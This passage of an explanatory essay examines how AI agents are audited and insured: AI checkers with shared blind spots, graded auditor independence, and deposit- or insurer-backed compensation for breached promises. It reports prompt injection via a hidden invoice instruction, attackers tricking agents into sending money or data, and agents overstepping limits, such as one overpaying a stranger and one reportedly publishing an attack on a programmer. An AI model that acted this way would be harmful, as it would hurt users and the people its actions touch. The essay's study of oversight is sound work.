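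A signature is also weaker when each person assumes someone else did the reading. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said the brief had arrived at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it. People who judge such documents have made the same mistake. In April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that do not exist.

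Scientific papers have no opposing lawyer to check their references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. Journals and the sites that host unpublished papers caught only a fraction of them. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute, so probably few reviewers and editors tried. The count does not show how many errors they would have found if they had checked.

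### A checker with the same blind spots

A second AI agent can check the first cheaply, but Catalini and colleagues warned that it may have the same blind spots. Two agents that run on the same model learned from the same data, so a hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Models also tend to prefer their own writing, so a checker may overrate work in its own style.

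*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a method from reliability engineering to show how much shared causes of error weaken checking. If an agent and its checker each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are unrelated, the checker catches 90 of every 100 faults that the agent missed. If 90 per cent of the checker's misses come from something it shares with the agent, it catches only 10. Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps, because they all miss the same 90.

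Using models from different makers helps but is not enough. In one test, nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones. Those judges were rating generated text, so the result may not apply exactly to auditing, but it suggests that a panel of AI reviewers gives much less protection than its size implies.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit include three grades, each from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, what the auditor shares with the agent, and how hard the evidence is to fake.

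| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could fake the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the same model version | The company that runs the agent or its logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most a cloud provider | A provider that invents a record before signing it |
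| 3 | A body that a regulator or other third party appoints and pays | No AI component, and fixed rules settle the key checks | Someone who breaks the secure hardware |

In their model, a checker graded 0 for shared parts catches 10 of every 100 faults that the agent missed. A grade 1 checker catches 29, a grade 2 checker 51 and a grade 3 checker 86. They derived the grade 2 figure from the panel of AI judges and assumed the others, so the figures illustrate the argument and do not measure any real audit. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60 per cent of what it finds. Under these assumptions, a company that checks its agent with a second agent of the same family would find and report at most 5.9 per cent of the missed faults.

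An auditor's overall score is its lowest grade. A regulator's own auditor would therefore score 0 if it used the agent's model to read the agent's account of itself. The accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports and the firms that audit evidence for AIUC-1 could score at most 2 because the vendor pays them. An auditor that cannot find out which model the agent runs on gets at most 1 for shared parts. This is likely to happen when model providers publish too little for outsiders to confirm which version is in use.

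Using the lowest grade as the overall grade stops a company from hiding one serious weakness behind two strengths. But a 2 for payment is not equivalent to a 2 for evidence, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that splitting one level in two would change the results. They also warn that a top grade doesn't show whether the auditor asked the right questions. A genuine, signed record may cover only the first part of a file that was too long for the tool to read in full.

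### A deposit in place of a good name

Catching an error does not compensate the person it harmed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. A customer may also need the seller's own logs to prove a claim. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system that pays out automatically when an agent breaks a promise. The company that provides the agent puts up the money, and no insurer is involved.

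A provider might promise that its email assistant will write only to people on a list. The provider turns this promise into a rule that a program can test: every address in the record must be on the list. It then stores a fingerprint of the rule and the list on a public blockchain, along with the sum it will pay for a breach. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text. Any change to the text would produce a different code, so the provider cannot quietly rewrite the promise later.

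Next it places a deposit in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that releases money only under fixed conditions. One deposit backs the promise to every customer, and anyone can see how much remains.

The provider's software records each email the assistant sends and the result. The provider keeps the full record because it may contain private data, but the customer's software receives a signed fingerprint of the record after each action. If anyone later changes an entry, the record will no longer match the fingerprint.

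A customer who notices an email to a stranger files a challenge and puts down a bond, which discourages baseless claims. The provider then has three days to give the record to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and runs the rule. If the assistant broke the promise, the smart contract pays the customer the agreed sum and returns the bond. Otherwise, the provider receives the bond. The implant maker PIP could hide its industrial gel before each inspection, but a provider that withholds or alters the record automatically loses the challenge.

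### How many breaches the system caught

Hua and colleagues connected the system to two popular open-source agents and put 16 challenges through a live blockchain. Recording a session cost less than one US cent, and the verifier took about a third of a second to check a record of 10,000 actions, which a person could not read in a day. This kind of checking can therefore keep up with an agent's speed.

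They also ran agents through three standard tests to see how many breaches their rules would catch. The system flagged 451 of the 709 runs with a breach, or 64 per cent, and raised false alarms in 20 of 298 clean runs. In 427 of the runs with a breach, an attacker had tricked the agent into an action such as sending money or private data to the wrong place, and the system caught 93 per cent of these. But in the tests of customer service and office work, which look more like what businesses buy, it flagged only 52 of the 282 runs with a breach, or 18 per cent.

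The main reason was that the agents had asked for and received permission in ordinary conversation, which the rules could not process. When Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts in a fixed format, detection in those two tests rose to 59 per cent.

Even deciding which runs contained a breach was difficult. For those two tests, three AI models voted on each run. Two people then judged 30 sampled runs from each test, settling disagreements by discussion. The models' vote matched the people's judgment in 27 of the 30 customer service runs and 24 of the 30 office runs, so the detection rates are approximate.

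The false alarms would cost honest providers money. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The agent sent the email, but the system counted a breach because her address was not on the list.

A dishonest provider can also empty its own deposit. If it knows a reliable way to make its agent misbehave, it can pose as a customer, trigger the breach and collect the money before any real victim files a claim. Hua and colleagues reply that the trick works only once because everyone can see the empty deposit, and the provider loses its reputation. These deterrents are weak if the provider can reopen under a new name for a few cents.

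### A $1,000 deposit behind a $50,000 loss

The tests did not cover how large a deposit should be, and the provider chooses the amount. If it set aside $1,000 and the email assistant caused a $50,000 loss by sending a client's trade secrets to a competitor, the client would receive 2 per cent of the loss. A later victim would receive nothing unless somebody topped up the deposit.

The deposit also gives the provider little reason to be careful. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of such a leak from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would save the client an average of $2,000 a year, but the provider only $40 of its deposit. Unless it fears a lawsuit or the loss of other customers, the provider will skip any safeguard that costs more than $40 a year. A provider that could sell the secrets for $5,000 would still be $4,000 ahead after forfeiting the deposit.

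A $50,000 deposit for each customer would solve both problems, but it would be expensive. A provider with 200 customers would have to lock up $10 million. If investors want 8 per cent a year on that money, the deposit costs $4,000 a year per customer. With a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year, it would protect against an average loss of $500 a year.

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that an insurer post the deposit instead. The agent pays a premium, and perhaps a deductible, and gives the insurer private access to its records. A customer who suffers a loss claims from the insurer. If the insurer refuses to pay, the customer can post a bond and take the dispute to an outside verifier, and the insurer must then match the bond. The losing side forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. An insurer that expects to lose will pay at once, so the expensive verifier should seldom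 be needed.

An insurer can lock up less money because its customers rarely all suffer losses in the same year. With 200 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, it should expect two leaks a year, and $350,000 would cover every claim in all but about one year in 1,000. Locking up that sum at 8 per cent costs $140 per customer instead of $4,000. The saving disappears if one faulty model causes all the leaks at once, a danger that also worries conventional insurers of AI.

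Hu and Chen prove that everyone behaves honestly under certain conditions, but they have not built the system. The insurer's stake must be at least as large as the loss, here $50,000. The agent's deductible plus the value of its future business must exceed what it could gain by cheating. If the secrets are worth $5,000 and the deductible is $1,000, the future business must be worth more than $4,000. The proof assumes that the verifier always discovers the truth. That may be nearly right for an email to a stranger, but with bad advice, discovering the truth is the hardest part. Hu and Chen list collusion between insurers and agents among the unsolved problems.

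ERC-8004, the blockchain standard whose reviews proved easy to fake, could help customers find agents that have such backing. Hu and Chen say it already allows for agents with money at stake, and for validators who re-run a job and stake money on the result. Re-running a job is a good test of a calculation, which should give the same answer twice, but a poor test of a negotiation or a legal memo, where two agents can reasonably produce different work.

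### Which promises can software judge?

Deposits work best for promises about actions that leave a clear record. The examples below draw on the rules and incidents that Hua and colleagues describe.

| Promise | What software can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Email only people on a list | Who received each email | Permission that the customer gave in conversation |
| Pay only approved sellers, below a limit | The seller and the amount | Whether the purchase was sensible |
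| Ask before deleting files | Whether approval came before the command | Which files the command went on to delete |
| Publish nothing defamatory | What the agent published | Whether it was defamatory |
| Give sound advice | What the agent advised | Whether the advice was sound |

Simple limits could have caught some expensive mistakes. One agent sent a stranger cryptocurrency that its operator valued at about $450,000, when the stranger had asked for about $320. A spending limit would have flagged the payment without anyone having to work out why the agent made it. Such a rule would not have helped when another agent reportedly published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. Software could confirm that the article existed, but someone would have to decide whether it was unfair.

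Much of what people pay professionals for falls into the last row of the table. A provider could replace the promise of sound legal advice with one that software can judge, such as a promise that a licensed lawyer will approve every brief before filing. The record would show that the lawyer approved the brief, but not whether the lawyer had read it.
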